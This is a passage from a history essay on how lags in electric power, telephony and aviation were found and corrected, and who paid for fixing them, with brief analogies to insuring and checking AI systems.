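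Hughes traced Britain's lag to a series of laws, beginning in 1882, that kept electricity supply within the boundaries of local governments such as parishes and vestries, some of them medieval in origin. He found no shortage of good physicists, engineers or equipment. The Institution of Electrical Engineers complained that economic considerations alone should set the limits of a system. Local governments had a reason to resist, since they could not easily regulate or buy a company whose power station was in one district and whose transformers were in another. A parish that wanted control therefore saw the law as working as intended, even though engineers saw a lag.

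The critical problem was therefore to change the law, which no inventor could do alone. In 1926, 44 years after the first Act, Parliament created a Central Electricity Board to build a national grid and standardise its frequency. The lag lasted for decades even though it plainly cost companies money, because the people who could remove it did not bear the losses.

### Wires over New York

Edison buried cables under lower Manhattan from the start. Competitors hung theirs from poles because it was much cheaper than digging trenches and insulating the lines, according to a City University of New York history of the period. By 1887 some of these wires carried up to 6,000 volts for arc lamps, which were very bright street lamps, and ran among telegraph, telephone and alarm wires. Defunct companies had left about a third of the wires to rot.

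The city began to fight seriously over the wires in 1884. Whenever it passed an ordinance to bury them, businessmen such as Jay Gould, the head of Western Union, obtained an injunction. A blizzard in March 1888 brought down poles all over the city, but even then the Brush Electric Company threatened to leave rather than bury its wires.

Six people were then killed in New York in five weeks, most of them electrical workers and one a fruit dealer, according to *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison, October 22nd, 1889*. Brown, an electrical engineer, was not a neutral witness, because he was campaigning against alternating current with secret help from Edison's company. But other records confirm the worst case. On 11 October the lineman John Feeks touched a telegraph wire that a high-voltage line had electrified some blocks away, and his burning body hung over a lunchtime crowd of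 thousands for most of an hour.

After a coroner called the overhead wires a constant danger to life, the Board of Electrical Control declined to adopt Mayor Hugh Grant's motion to remove badly insulated ones. Four days later, Grant ordered the current for the arc lights shut off, according to NYC Municipal Archives' *The Electric Grid*. The courts now refused to protect the poles, and work crews began cutting them down. Many streets stayed dark that winter, partly because city officials had done little to get the underground conduits built. The last overhead wires in Manhattan came down in 1904, according to Geographic Guide's *Wired Cityscapes in New York City*.

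The technology to make the streets safer already existed. Edison had buried cables since 1882, and Chicago and most European cities required companies to bury high-voltage lines. Yet five years passed between the start of the city's campaign and the first large-scale removals. The harm fell mainly on people who had no say in where the wires went. The mayor's order changed the companies' incentives, because they could no longer earn lighting revenue while their wires were unsafe.

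Edison's company had a commercial reason to publicise the danger, and Brown's remedy would have helped Edison more than the public. Brown proposed limiting alternating current to 300 volts. A company sending power at 3,000 volts would then have needed a hundred times as much copper, which would have ended long-distance transmission. Burying and insulating the wires made the streets safer without giving up the system's goal of sending power over long distances.

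### Fires and the insurers

Bad wiring also caused fires, and the cost fell on fire insurers, which had money and kept records. They issued rules for electrical wiring from the early 1880s. *Underwriters Laboratories Inc* recounts that local insurance authorities turned to William Henry Merrill, a young electrical inspector, when fires kept breaking out in the cheap jute covering the Palace of Electricity at the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago. According to Scientific American's *Safety Science Expands to Meet Global Threats*, the fair had few electrical fires, and its deadliest fire, which killed 17 people, started at a badly designed smokestack.

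Merrill then opened a small laboratory in Chicago with $350 of equipment and signed its first test report on 24 March 1894, as Brady recounts in *129 Years*. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, and insurance underwriters and equipment manufacturers paid for its tests. An insurer pays when wiring causes a fire in any of the thousands of buildings it covers, so it gains from finding a dangerous switch before builders install it. It can also refuse cover or charge more if a building fails inspection, which gives the owner a reason to pay for better wiring and the manufacturer a reason to submit its products for testing. Some people now propose this arrangement for AI.

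By the end of the nineteenth century there were more than five nationally recognised electrical standards, according to PASS, and manufacturers and electricians struggled to follow them all. A joint conference of the interested groups met in 1896, and the first National Electrical Code followed in 1897. The code was voluntary until cities and states wrote it into law, but insurers could pressure owners to follow it before then.

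### Two blackouts

Utilities later connected their grids, largely to save money. Suppose a utility has ten 100-megawatt generators, each out of order 5% of the time, and must meet a steady demand of 800 megawatts. It runs short when three or more generators are out at once, which happens for about 100 hours a year if failures are independent. If it connects to an identical neighbour, the two run short only when at least five of their 20 generators are out, or about 23 hours a year. Both utilities get a more reliable supply without buying another generator.

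But the connection can also let one failure cause others. On 9 November 1965, a protective relay near Niagara Falls, set too low for the power the line was carrying, disconnected one of five lines running toward Toronto. The other four could not carry the extra load and disconnected within seconds. The power that had been flowing north surged into New York State instead, and about 30 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity, some for up to 13 hours.

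Congress considered a bill to give federal regulators authority over reliability but did not pass it. In 1968 the utilities founded the National Electric Reliability Council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It wrote rules for operating the connected grids, and its members followed them voluntarily. By the late 1990s NERC itself was asking for binding rules, because a utility that spent money on following the voluntary ones was still exposed to failures caused by neighbours that did not.

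On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the Ohio control room of the utility FirstEnergy stopped working without alerting the operators. Over the next hour and a half, three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees that it had not trimmed enough, although none was carrying more power than its rating allowed. The operators did not understand what was happening in time to cut demand locally, and a little after four o'clock the failure spread. About 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost power. The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion, and people other than FirstEnergy's shareholders bore nearly all of it.

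A joint American and Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's rules, but nobody could fine it. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made such rules enforceable, and the first set became mandatory in June 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Blackouts on that scale are rare, so it is hard to measure how much this helped. But advice alone was not enough in Texas. After a cold spell in 2011 shut down power plants there, federal regulators and NERC recommended better protection against freezing. Many plants still lacked it in February 2021, when another freeze left more than 4.5 million homes and businesses without power.

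### How fast effort came and who paid

| Lag | Recognised | Corrected | What forced the change | Who paid first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short range of direct current | About 1880 | 1886 to 1895 | Lost sales | Investors |
| London's divided supply | Before 1914 | From 1926 | Act of Parliament | A public board |
| Overhead wires in New York | By 1884 | 1889 to 1904 | Deaths, the mayor and the courts | Electricity and telegraph companies |
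| Fires from wiring | Early 1880s | Standards from 1894 to 1897 | Insurers' losses | Insurers and manufacturers |
| Spreading blackouts | 1965 | Binding rules in 2007 | A second large blackout | Utilities |

The dates are not strictly comparable, because a correction in the table is a working invention in one row and a set of enforceable rules in another. Customers also eventually paid for most of these corrections through their bills. Even so, companies recognised the short range of direct current and had a solution in about six years, without any government telling them to find one. The first binding rules to prevent a repeat of the 1965 blackout came 42 years after it.

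The first of the five questions, whether the lag limits what the builders want, accounts for much of this difference. Short range limited sales immediately, dangerous wires did so only after New York turned off the lights, and bad wiring did so when insurers objected. People usually recognized the problems, although the faults behind both blackouts were partly hidden until they mattered. The critical problems were also definite enough to work on: the voltage had to be raised, the wires buried, the switches tested and the trees trimmed. But money came slowly when the company that had to pay was not the one that would suffer. Alternating current and the rotary converter together dealt with the distance problem, while the safety problems needed ordinary repairs that someone had to enforce.

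Utilities sometimes improved safety and reliability without being forced to. Edison buried the cables partly because he worried that killing a customer would ruin the business. Elihu Thomson, whose company sold alternating current, developed lightning protection and a switch that cut off power surges, and held back alternating-current lighting for homes until there was a safer transformer. Utilities paid for batteries and for links to neighbouring utilities because outages lost sales and annoyed customers, who in the 1880s could go back to gas.

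These companies were protecting their own equipment and customers. Trimming trees in Ohio would also have protected FirstEnergy's customers, but most of the people who lost power in the 2003 blackout bought their electricity from other companies.

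## Telephony: weak signals, distortion and human operators

For most of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran most of the American telephone network. It owned the long-distance lines, many of the local companies and the factory that made their equipment, so a weakness in one part of the network usually cost it money in another. AT&T spent decades making speech travel farther and arrive more clearly, but it took much longer to replace the operators who connected calls by hand. Inventors had built machines that could connect calls by the 1890s, and AT&T closed its last manual exchange in 1978.

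### Why speech faded

Around 1900, a battery strengthened the voice current at the speaker's end of a telephone line, but nothing along the line strengthened it again. Each mile of line loses the same share of the power that reaches it, so the losses compound. If a cable halves the power every mile, about a thousandth of it is left after ten miles and a billionth after thirty. Sending a thousand times as much power would carry the voice only ten miles farther. Thicker wire lost less, but the cost of the copper rose with the square of the distance, as it did for Edison.

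High sounds also faded faster than low ones. An ordinary cable that delivered a tenth of the power at 500 cycles a second delivered only about a hundredth at 2,000. Consonants depend on the higher frequencies, so a distant voice was muffled as well as faint.

The English physicist Oliver Heaviside worked out the reason in the 1880s. A pair of wires has resistance (R), inductance (L), which opposes changes in the current, capacitance (C), which stores charge between the wires, and some leakage through the insulation (G). Heaviside found that all frequencies fade equally and travel at the same speed if

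R / L = G / C

Real cables leaked very little, so the left side was much larger than the right. A company could reduce R by buying more copper or reduce C by making the cable wider, but both were expensive. More leakage would have balanced the equation but weakened the signal. The remaining choice was to add inductance. Once a line has enough inductance, the loss per mile is roughly (R/2) × √(C/L), so quadrupling the inductance halves the loss.

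In 1893 Heaviside suggested doing this with coils of wire placed at intervals along the line. He had explained the lag, but he had not given engineers a definite problem to work on, because he never specified how big the coils should be or how far apart. That may be why the British Post Office, which ran the country's telegraphs, did not take up the idea.

George Campbell, an engineer at AT&T, did so a few years later. The company had asked him to study a special cable of iron and copper, but the budget was too small for a proper trial. Campbell calculated that ordinary coils would work as well if they were close enough together, roughly ten per wavelength of the highest frequency, and that existing manholes were close enough to hold them. In September 1899 he tested these loading coils on 46 miles of cable in Boston, and the first loaded cable opened to the public there the following May.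 Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering, reports that the coils cut the loss to a third or a quarter.

Michael Pupin, a professor at Columbia University, applied for a patent on loading coils in December 1899, before AT&T had filed Campbell's application. AT&T's lawyers had removed the tables of coil sizes from Campbell's draft, which weakened the company's case. If AT&T fought Pupin in court, a judge might decide that Heaviside had published the idea first, so nobody could patent it. AT&T therefore bought Pupin's rights to keep control of the technology, although it already had Campbell's version. It had paid Pupin $200,000 by January 1901 and $455,000 by 1917. By one estimate, the coils saved the company $100 million in the first quarter of the century. Heaviside had never patented the idea and made no money from it.

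### The transcontinental line

By 1911 loaded lines reached 2,100 miles, from New York to Denver, but listeners could barely understand the speech at the other end. AT&T had started a project in 1909 to extend the line to California. It then controlled only about half the country's telephones, and its local competitors could not offer long-distance calls. AT&T's chief engineer, John Carty, also thought a good amplifier might put the company "in a position of control" over wireless telephony, which threatened its business.

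The coils only slowed the loss. To go farther, engineers needed a repeater, an amplifier that restores the signal partway along the line. On the cable that halves the power every mile, a repeater every ten miles has to multiply the power by only a thousand, so the signal never fades to a billionth of its original power.

Mechanical repeaters already existed, in which a telephone receiver shook a microphone connected to the next stretch of line. But the moving parts lagged behind the voice and distorted it, so engineers could use only a few repeaters in a row. Frank Jewett, whom Carty put in charge of the line, concluded that a better repeater had to have practically no inertia and asked the physicist Robert Millikan for help. Millikan sent several recent students. One of them, Harold Arnold, studied the audion, a radio device invented by Lee de Forest, and by 1913 had turned it into a high-vacuum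 tube that could amplify telephone signals dependably. Mindell reports the historian Hugh Aitken's argument that Carty had delayed AT&T by several years when he closed a Boston department that was investigating the audion.

The line opened in 1915 with 130,000 poles, loading coils every eight miles and eight vacuum-tube repeaters. A three-minute call cost more than $20 and carried only a third of the usual range of frequencies. By 1920 engineers had taken all the coils off the line. The coils were a correction that had saved a fortune, but twenty years after their introduction they were holding the line back, because they slowed the signal and so made echoes worse. With better repeaters the company no longer needed them, and removing them more than tripled the signal's speed.

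### Distortion that adds up

AT&T next wanted to make long-distance calls cheaper by sending several conversations over one pair of wires. Carrier transmission does this by shifting each voice to its own band of higher frequencies. But higher frequencies fade faster, and signals fade much faster in cables than on open wires. According to Mindell, the original transcontinental line needed fewer than ten repeaters, but a carrier version would need 40, and a cable of the same length would need 200.

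Every repeater also distorted the signal a little. An ideal amplifier multiplies each part of a signal by the same number, but a vacuum tube amplifies strong and weak parts slightly differently. This adds new frequencies, some of which fall in the bands of other conversations, so one caller hears another. Harold Black, who joined AT&T's manufacturing arm as an engineer in 1921, worked out that distortion grows roughly in proportion to the number of amplifiers in a string. To keep the total distortion of 1,000 amplifiers as low as that of one working alone, each would have to distort the signal about 1,000 times less.

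Black first tried to make better tubes, with little success. He then restated the problem as removing the distortion after the tube had produced it. His 1923 circuit subtracted the original signal from a reduced copy of the output, which left only the distortion. A second amplifier then cancelled it. The circuit worked in the laboratory, but someone had to adjust it every hour. A line with 200 repeaters would have needed 4,800 adjustments a day.

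On 2 August 1927, on the ferry to work, Black thought of a simpler way and sketched it on a blank page of the *New York Times*. Black himself said, in an account quoted in *Harold Black and the Negative-Feedback Amplifier*, that the idea came after years of study and many failures.

The idea was to return part of the amplifier's output to its input and subtract it there. Suppose the tubes multiply their input by A, and a separate circuit returns a fraction β of the output. If the signal coming in is x and the signal going out is y, the tubes receive x − βy, so

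y = A(x − βy), and therefore y / x = A / (1 + Aβ)

With A at 10,000 and β at 0.01, the feedback amplifier multiplies the signal by 99.0. If the tubes age until A is only 5,000, it still multiplies the signal by 98.0. This stability matters most on a long line. If the tubes in each of 40 repeaters lose a tenth of their gain and nobody readjusts them, the signal at the far end falls to about 1.5% of its former strength without feedback, but only to 96% with it. Feedback also divides the distortion by 1 + Aβ, which is 101 when A is 10,000.

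Negative feedback reduces an amplifier's gain. An amplifier that could multiply a signal by 10,000 now multiplies it by 99, so a second one has to follow it to recover most of the lost gain. This seemed absurd to engineers who had struggled to make tubes amplify at all.

Black made the amplifier's gain depend mainly on the feedback circuit rather than on the tubes, which were no better than before. The feedback circuit could consist of resistors and other simple parts that hardly change with age. If β is wrong by 1%, the gain is wrong by about 1% too, and more amplification will not correct it. The method therefore works only when the feedback circuit is more dependable than the amplifier it corrects.

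### What Black left out

Black later recalled realising on the ferry that the amplifier would work if he kept it from "singing", or producing a tone of its own. Mindell compared this story with the patent files and found that Black's 1928 application did not mention singing. When Black resubmitted it in 1932, he used "stability" to mean constant amplification despite ageing tubes and changes in batteries and temperature. He added that the invention dealt with singing only "in a very secondary way".

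His colleagues had good reason to worry about singing. A signal takes time to travel around the loop, and at some frequency it comes back half a cycle late, so subtracting it has the same effect as adding it. If the signal at that frequency comes back at least as strong as it started, the tone continues or grows, and the amplifier is useless. According to Black, Arnold, by then director of research, refused to accept the design and told him to build conventional amplifiers. Black's laboratory assistant remembered that Black "simply assumed that it did not sing".

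Harry Nyquist, a physicist at AT&T, supplied the missing theory in 1932. In his method, an engineer opens the loop, measures how much it strengthens and delays each frequency, and plots the results as a curve. The engineer can then tell whether the closed loop will oscillate by checking where the curve lies relative to a single point on the graph. Hendrik Bode then worked out how much feedback a designer could safely use. For one amplifier that had to carry signals up to a million cycles a second, designers had to control the response up to 30 million to keep it stable.

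Black published his own account in *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers* (Black, 1934), which includes a design principle for avoiding singing. He blamed company secrecy for the seven-year delay in publishing. Mindell argues that secrecy can explain at most five of those years, because Nyquist had published by then. In Mindell's version, Black's idea was valuable, but no one could rely on it until other people supplied the mathematics.

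AT&T could afford this work and had somewhere to try it. For a trial at Morristown, New Jersey, engineers looped a 25-mile cable back and forth to make an 850-mile circuit, with all 78 feedback repeaters in one building. A system based on the trial went into service in the late 1930s and carried 12 conversations at a time.

### Operators at the switchboard

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting his calls. Independent companies began to use it, especially in small rural exchanges where it was hard to have an operator on duty all night. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it didn't save much money or improve the service.

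Operators allowed the network to keep growing. Between 1902 and 1922, the number of telephones in the United States rose from 2.4 million to 14.3 million, annual calls rose from 5.1 billion to 24.6 billion, and the industry's workforce grew from about 79,000 to 312,000. In the 1920 census, 65% of telephone workers with a known occupation were operators, most of them young women.

In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) ask why AT&T took so long to replace its human operators, even though it had money, skilled managers, its own factory and full knowledge of the technology. Their first answer is that connecting calls was tied to nearly everything else the company did. Operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped callers in emergencies. Callers asked for exchanges by name, which a dial with only digits could not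 handle, so AT&T printed letters beside the digits. It also had to replace telephones and directories, rewire or rebuild exchanges, persuade regulators to approve new rates, and teach the public to dial, partly through announcements in cinemas.

In their model, automating only one task can raise the total cost. Suppose a machine saves 15% of an activity's basic cost in switching and another 15% in billing, and using the same method for both saves 20%. With operators and handwritten tickets, the activity costs 80% of the basic amount. If the company automates only the switching, it saves 15 points but loses the 20 it saved by using the same method for both, so the cost rises to 85%. If it automates both, the cost falls to 50%. A manager who tried only the new switch would reasonably conclude that it was not worth having.

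This can explain the delay before 1919, when AT&T opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, but not the 59 years after it. By then the company knew what to change. Dial telephones made up 32% of its system in 1930 and 60% in 1940, and the remainder took until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates when cities switched over, and compared these with census records for 2,992 cities. Size mattered most:

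| City's rank by population in 1910 | Share with dial service by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 98% |
| 51 to 100 | 79% |
| 101 to 500 | 31% |
| All others | 7% |

They attribute this to the number of possible connections, which grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. An exchange area with 45,000 subscribers has about a billion possible connections, and one with 90,000 has about four billion. If the cost of manual service grows the same way, machines save far more in a city than in a town.

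The square law is probably too strong, since operators connect only the calls people make, not every pair who might talk. The industry's employees per million calls fell from 15.5 in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, while the number of telephones grew almost fivefold. But a national average could hide rising costs in the largest cities, where one call might pass through two or three operators. The independents' rural exchanges don't fit the pattern either, because even a very small exchange needed somebody awake at night.

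AT&T's monopoly may have slowed its switch to automatic exchanges, but similar delays occurred elsewhere. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. In Australia, the dates were 1912 and 1991. State-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so neither case shows what competition would have done.

### Why AT&T corrected one lag and hired people for the other

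Fading and distortion directly limited what AT&T wanted, a national network that its competitors could not match. Engineers recognised both easily because anyone on the line could hear them and instruments could measure them. Turning them into critical problems was harder. Heaviside's theory could not be applied until Campbell worked out how to space the loading coils, and Black had to stop trying to perfect the vacuum tube. AT&T funded the work because it would keep most of the savings, and the work produced real corrections.

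AT&T had much more reason to pay for Black's research because it owned the whole line. Suppose 40 companies had each owned one repeater between New York and San Francisco. A company that removed 90% of its own repeater's distortion would have reduced the total by only 2.25%. Callers would hardly have noticed, so none of the 40 would have had much reason to fund the work. AT&T could install the improvement in all 40 repeaters and collect the revenue from the whole line. FirstEnergy's neighbours, by contrast, had no way to make it trim its trees.

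Still, AT&T owned the switchboards too, so ownership alone did not produce a quick correction. Switching was corrected more slowly because people could do it well. An internal history from 1937 described manual service as fast, accurate and dependable in exchange areas of practically all sizes. For years switching did not keep the builders from meeting their goals, so by that test it was not yet a reverse salient. When it began to limit them in the cities, they recognised the problem and spent money on research, but they could keep hiring operators while the research went on. Companies that have people check an AI system's output use labour in much the same way. Labour was not a practical remedy for a fading signal, because although a clerk in Denver could have repeated each sentence to San Francisco, few customers would have paid for such a conversation.

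Operators kept the network growing, but their work also made the lag harder to correct later. Each new exchange gave AT&T more switchboards and billing routines that it would eventually have to change, and more customers who were used to asking a person for a number.

### When operators became too costly

According to the internal history from 1937, AT&T moved toward automation in the late 1910s because manual service was becoming too complicated, suitable operators were scarce, and their wages were rising. In 1917 AT&T's engineers recommended automatic switching for large cities with several exchanges and expected it to cut the number of operators needed by 70% to 80%. An internal memo from 1930 warned that at the current rate of growth the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities.

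AT&T caused part of the shortage itself by hiring only women who met narrow requirements of background and behaviour. Feigenbaum and Gross also find that cities where more young women already had jobs did not automate sooner, but that the share of working young women who were operators was growing quickly before a city automated. So the pressure to automate seems to have come more from the company's growth than from a general shortage of workers.

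The savings were smaller than the engineers had hoped, at least at first. Feigenbaum and Gross describe a fall of nearly 50% in operators after a changeover in cities of up to 100,000 people, but their estimate, −0.443 in logarithms, works out to about 36%. Companies still needed operators for long-distance, information and emergency calls, and they hired more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers.

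Operators bore part of the burden of the change. In a companion study, *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross find that later generations of young women found other work, but that women who were operators when the machines arrived were more likely, ten years later, to be in lower-paid occupations or no longer working. AT&T did not count these losses when it compared wages with the price of a switch.

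Operators therefore became too expensive at different times in different exchanges, depending on how many calls each exchange handled and how cheap the equipment had become. The largest cities reached that point around 1917. Santa Catalina Island, off California, had only about 2,000 residents when its operators connected their last local calls in June 1978.

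## Aviation: control in the air and the reduction of accidents

AT&T could keep adding operators while it worked on automatic switches. People who tried to fly in the 1890s had no such workaround, because an aircraft crashed if its pilot could not balance it. Poor control held flight back until the Wright brothers solved the problem. Once airlines were selling seats, poor safety did not hold aviation back in the same way, because they could stay in business even though some of their aircraft crashed.

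### Balance and steering

In September 1901 Wilbur Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, with his brother Orville, gave a talk to a meeting of engineers. *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901) divided the difficulties of flight into building wings, generating power, and balancing and steering the machine in the air. He argued that balance and steering had fallen behind wings and engines, which were already good enough, and that all other difficulties were minor compared with balance. In his introduction to the talk, Octave Chanute, an engineer who also built gliders, gave figures for engines. The lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower fifteen years earlier, but some steam engines now weighed 10, and gas engines weighed 12½ to 15.

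A glider balances when its lift acts through the same point as its weight, but the centre of lift moves with every gust and every change in the wing's angle. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, tried to keep his gliders balanced by swinging his body to shift the weight. He made about two thousand glides this way before a fall killed him in 1896. The method works less well as machines get bigger. A 150-pound pilot who moves one foot to the side applies the same turning force to any glider, while the force of a gust grows with the area of the wing. Lilienthal's glider had 151 square feet of wing, and a machine carrying an engine as well as a pilot would need far more.

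The Wrights wanted a control that would become stronger as the wing got larger, so they twisted the wing. Wires turned one end of the wing to a steeper angle than the other, which gave that side more lift and raised it. A small movable surface in front controlled climbing and diving.

They also treated practice as part of the problem. Wright estimated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, and nobody would ride a bicycle through a crowded street with so little experience. They planned to tether a glider in a steady sea wind and practise by the hour. The plan failed at first because the 1900 glider lifted much less than Lilienthal's published tables predicted. Its wings should have carried a man at an angle of 3 degrees in a 21-mile-an-hour wind, but they needed about 20 degrees in a 25-mile-an-hour wind. The brothers got only about two minutes of gliding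 that year, although twisting the wings worked better than shifting the body.

So Wright had correctly identified the main lag but was too confident about the wings. The brothers spent part of the next winter measuring small wings in a wind tunnel. Twisting the wings also caused a new problem, because the wingtip with more lift had more drag and swung the nose the wrong way. In 1902 they corrected this with a movable rudder and made several hundred glides. They added an engine only after that, and made a powered flight on 17 December 1903.

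### Langley's engine

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had far more money. One of his unmanned steam-powered models flew three-quarters of a mile in 1896, and two years later the government gave him $51,000 to build a version that could carry a person, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *The Aerodrome*. Langley pressed the engine builder Stephen Balzer for less weight and more power, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly*. After Langley's assistant Charles Manly reworked the engine, it produced 53 horsepower and weighed 125 pounds, or about 2.4 pounds per horsepower. The Wrights' engine produced only 12 horsepower and weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower.

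Langley mostly enlarged the model, and All-Aero's *Langley Aerodrome A* judges that the model's structure and controls did not suit a full-sized aircraft. Manly had not practised in gliders. A catapult on a houseboat launched him over the Potomac on 7 October and 8 December 1903, and both times the machine ended up in the water.

Langley blamed the catapult, and the museum agrees that the machine apparently caught on it in October. PilotFriend's *Samuel P. Langley and the Aerodrome* describes the structure as unsound too. The aircraft never flew long enough to test whether Manly could steer it, so the failures are weaker evidence about control than the Wrights' success. They do show that money can go to the part that is already ahead, since Langley's backers paid for an engine six times better than necessary by weight, while the Wrights funded their work on control from their bicycle profits.

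### Flying without seeing

By the 1920s aeroplanes were fast enough to compete with trains, but trains ran in fog. Commercial pilots usually turned back or cancelled flights, according to IEEE's *First Blind Flight*, a proposal for a commemorative plaque. Airlines therefore lost business as well as lives in bad weather.

The Daniel Guggenheim Fund for the Promotion of Aeronautics paid for much of the early work on controlling aircraft and reducing accidents. Daniel Guggenheim, who had made a fortune in mining, set it up in January 1926 with his son Harry, a former naval aviator. He gave it $500,000, then $2 million and later another $500,000, according to HistoryNet, though IEEE puts the total at $2.5 million. The Guggenheims thought commercial aviation depended on passengers, who would come only if they believed flying was safe. They meant the Fund to last only until private companies found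 it profitable to carry on, and they closed it in 1930. By then it had paid for schools or research centres at ten universities.

For its Model Airway project, the Fund lent Western Air Express $155,000 at 5% interest to buy aircraft for flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco. Harry Guggenheim required aircraft that could fly with one engine stopped. The trip took three hours by air and 13½ by train. The Fund also allowed up to $27,500 for a year of weather reports along the route, and in that time the airway had no accident caused by weather. The airline repaid the loan but found it could not make money from passengers alone. The federal Weather Bureau took over the weather reports in July 1929 and began to extend them across the country.

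Weather reports could warn pilots about cloud but could not help them fly through it. An aeroplane left to itself drifts into a banked turn, in which the pilot's weight still presses straight down into the seat. At 15 degrees of bank that weight increases by only 3.5%, so the change is hard to notice. The nose drops and the speed rises. The pilot, who thinks the aeroplane is diving straight ahead, pulls back on the stick, which only tightens the turn. Invention & Technology's *Flying Blind* describes an Army flier who threw a blindfolded pigeon out of an aeroplane to see whether a bird could do better, and the pigeon also spun out of control.

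Gyroscopes could solve this, because a spinning wheel keeps its direction however the aeroplane moves. A gyroscopic turn indicator had existed since 1917, but pilots distrusted it. It seemed to work in clear air but fail in cloud, where it showed turns they could not feel. Charles Lindbergh had to parachute out of mail planes twice in 1926 before he learned to trust the instrument over his own senses.

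In 1928 the Fund opened a laboratory at Mitchel Field, Long Island, under James Doolittle, an Army stunt pilot with a doctorate from MIT. The laboratory's five goals included dispersing fog and shining lights through it. Its only clear success was building instruments that let a pilot fly without seeing outside. As with the ship's compass, engineers got further once they stopped trying to remove the interference and looked for a method it did not affect.

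Elmer Sperry's company, which had made that compass, built Doolittle a gyroscopic direction indicator and an artificial horizon, which showed a small silhouette of an aeroplane against a bar that stayed level with the ground. The instrument maker Paul Kollsman supplied an altimeter up to twenty times as accurate as the standard kind, and a government laboratory supplied the radio beacon. On 24 September 1929, after more than a hundred practice flights, Doolittle took off, flew a set course and landed, all with a hood over his cockpit. The flight lasted 15 minutes. According to the FAA's *Flying Blind*, a second pilot sat in front in case of trouble and kept his arms in view to show that he was not helping.

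Within three years the federal government had introduced pilot ratings that required instrument skills, and blind flying became routine for airlines during the 1930s.

### The Safe Aircraft Competition

Harry Guggenheim had also noticed in accident reports that most crashes began with a stall near the ground, when an aeroplane flew too slowly for its wings to hold it up. In 1927 the Fund offered $100,000 for a safer aircraft, plus five prizes of $10,000. According to HistoryNet, an entry had to be able to fly level at no more than 35 miles an hour, glide without power at no more than 38, and land over a 35-foot obstacle with a roll of no more than 300 feet. It also had to stay steady for five minutes in gusty air with the pilot's hands off the controls.

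Twenty-seven manufacturers announced entries, 15 aircraft arrived, and two reached the final. The Curtiss Tanager beat the other finalist, a British Handley Page aircraft that could not glide slowly enough. The Tanager had flaps along the rear edges of its wings and slots along the front that opened automatically. It could descend safely to the ground with the stick held fully back.

According to Visschedijk (2025), in *Curtiss 54 Tanager*, the prize roughly covered Curtiss's development costs, and Handley Page promptly sued for the same amount over its patent on the slots. In 1930 a grass fire under the parked Tanager destroyed it, and Curtiss built no more. The safety features were expensive, and in the Depression manufacturers kept new designs as simple as they could.

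The competition that the Tanager won was not meant to produce an aircraft for immediate universal use, according to a January 1930 news report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. Still, Doolittle's instruments were in ordinary use within a few years, while most of the Tanager's features were not.

Cost explains part of this. An airline could fit instruments to aircraft it already owned, whereas the Tanager's customers would have had to buy a new aeroplane. But the instruments also earned airlines revenue by letting them complete flights they would otherwise have cancelled because of fog. The Tanager's buyer would have paid extra to avoid a kind of accident that most pilots probably expected to avoid through skill. The victims of a stall were the pilot and passengers rather than outsiders, so people can undervalue protection even from dangers they face themselves.

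The flap itself became useful later, on airliners of the mid-1930s such as the Douglas DC-3, which had small wings for speed and needed flaps to land slowly enough. The automatic pilot had a similar history. Elmer Sperry's son Lawrence demonstrated one near Paris in 1914 by walking out onto the wing with his mechanic while the aeroplane flew itself. He won 50,000 francs in a French safety competition, but the device was too heavy and got in the way of combat manoeuvres. Airlines adopted a descendant of it in the 1930s, when pilots had to navigate, listen to the radio and watch their new instruments all at once.

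### From licences to air traffic control

Federal regulation began with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which had the Commerce Department license pilots, inspect aircraft and maintain air routes. Many in the industry had asked for regulation. Stunt pilots in war-surplus planes crashed in front of crowds at fairs, and careful airlines had trouble convincing the public that their own flights were safer.

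Crashes that killed famous people helped to tighten the rules. In 1931 a wing broke off a Fokker F-10, the type bought with the Guggenheim loan, and the crash killed the football coach Knute Rockne. The government temporarily grounded the model, and airlines soon turned to all-metal aircraft. A crash in 1935 killed Senator Bronson Cutting, and in 1938 Congress moved aviation regulation to an independent authority with its own safety board.

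Collisions were harder to prevent, because no airline could do it alone. Away from the controlled airways, pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding each other. Two airliners flying toward each other at 300 miles an hour each close the last two miles in 12 seconds, and jets at 550 would take less than seven. As with the compass and long-range guns, relying on pilots to see and avoid each other became inadequate because other parts of the system had improved.

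On 30 June 1956, a TWA Constellation and a United DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Controllers had no duty to separate aircraft in that airspace and no radar coverage of it. In the spring of 1958, military jets hit two more airliners, killing another 61 people. Civil and military authorities had been managing their traffic separately. That August, the Federal Aviation Act put all this traffic under one new agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

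The Federal Aviation Act came 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision, whereas electric utilities had no binding reliability rules until 42 years after the 1965 blackout. The number of deaths surely helps explain the difference. The airlines also stood to gain from a shared system that taxpayers would mostly fund, and they were about to spend heavily on jets that needed one.

### How much safer flying became

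Accident rates have fallen enormously, although long-run figures vary with the country and type of aircraft. The aviation website PlaneFYI's *How Aviation Became the Safest Form of Transport* gives these rough estimates:

| Period | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|
| 1950s | About 40 |
| 1970s | About 8 |
| 1990s | About 2 |
| 2010s | About 0.3 |
| 2020 to 2023 | About 0.15 |

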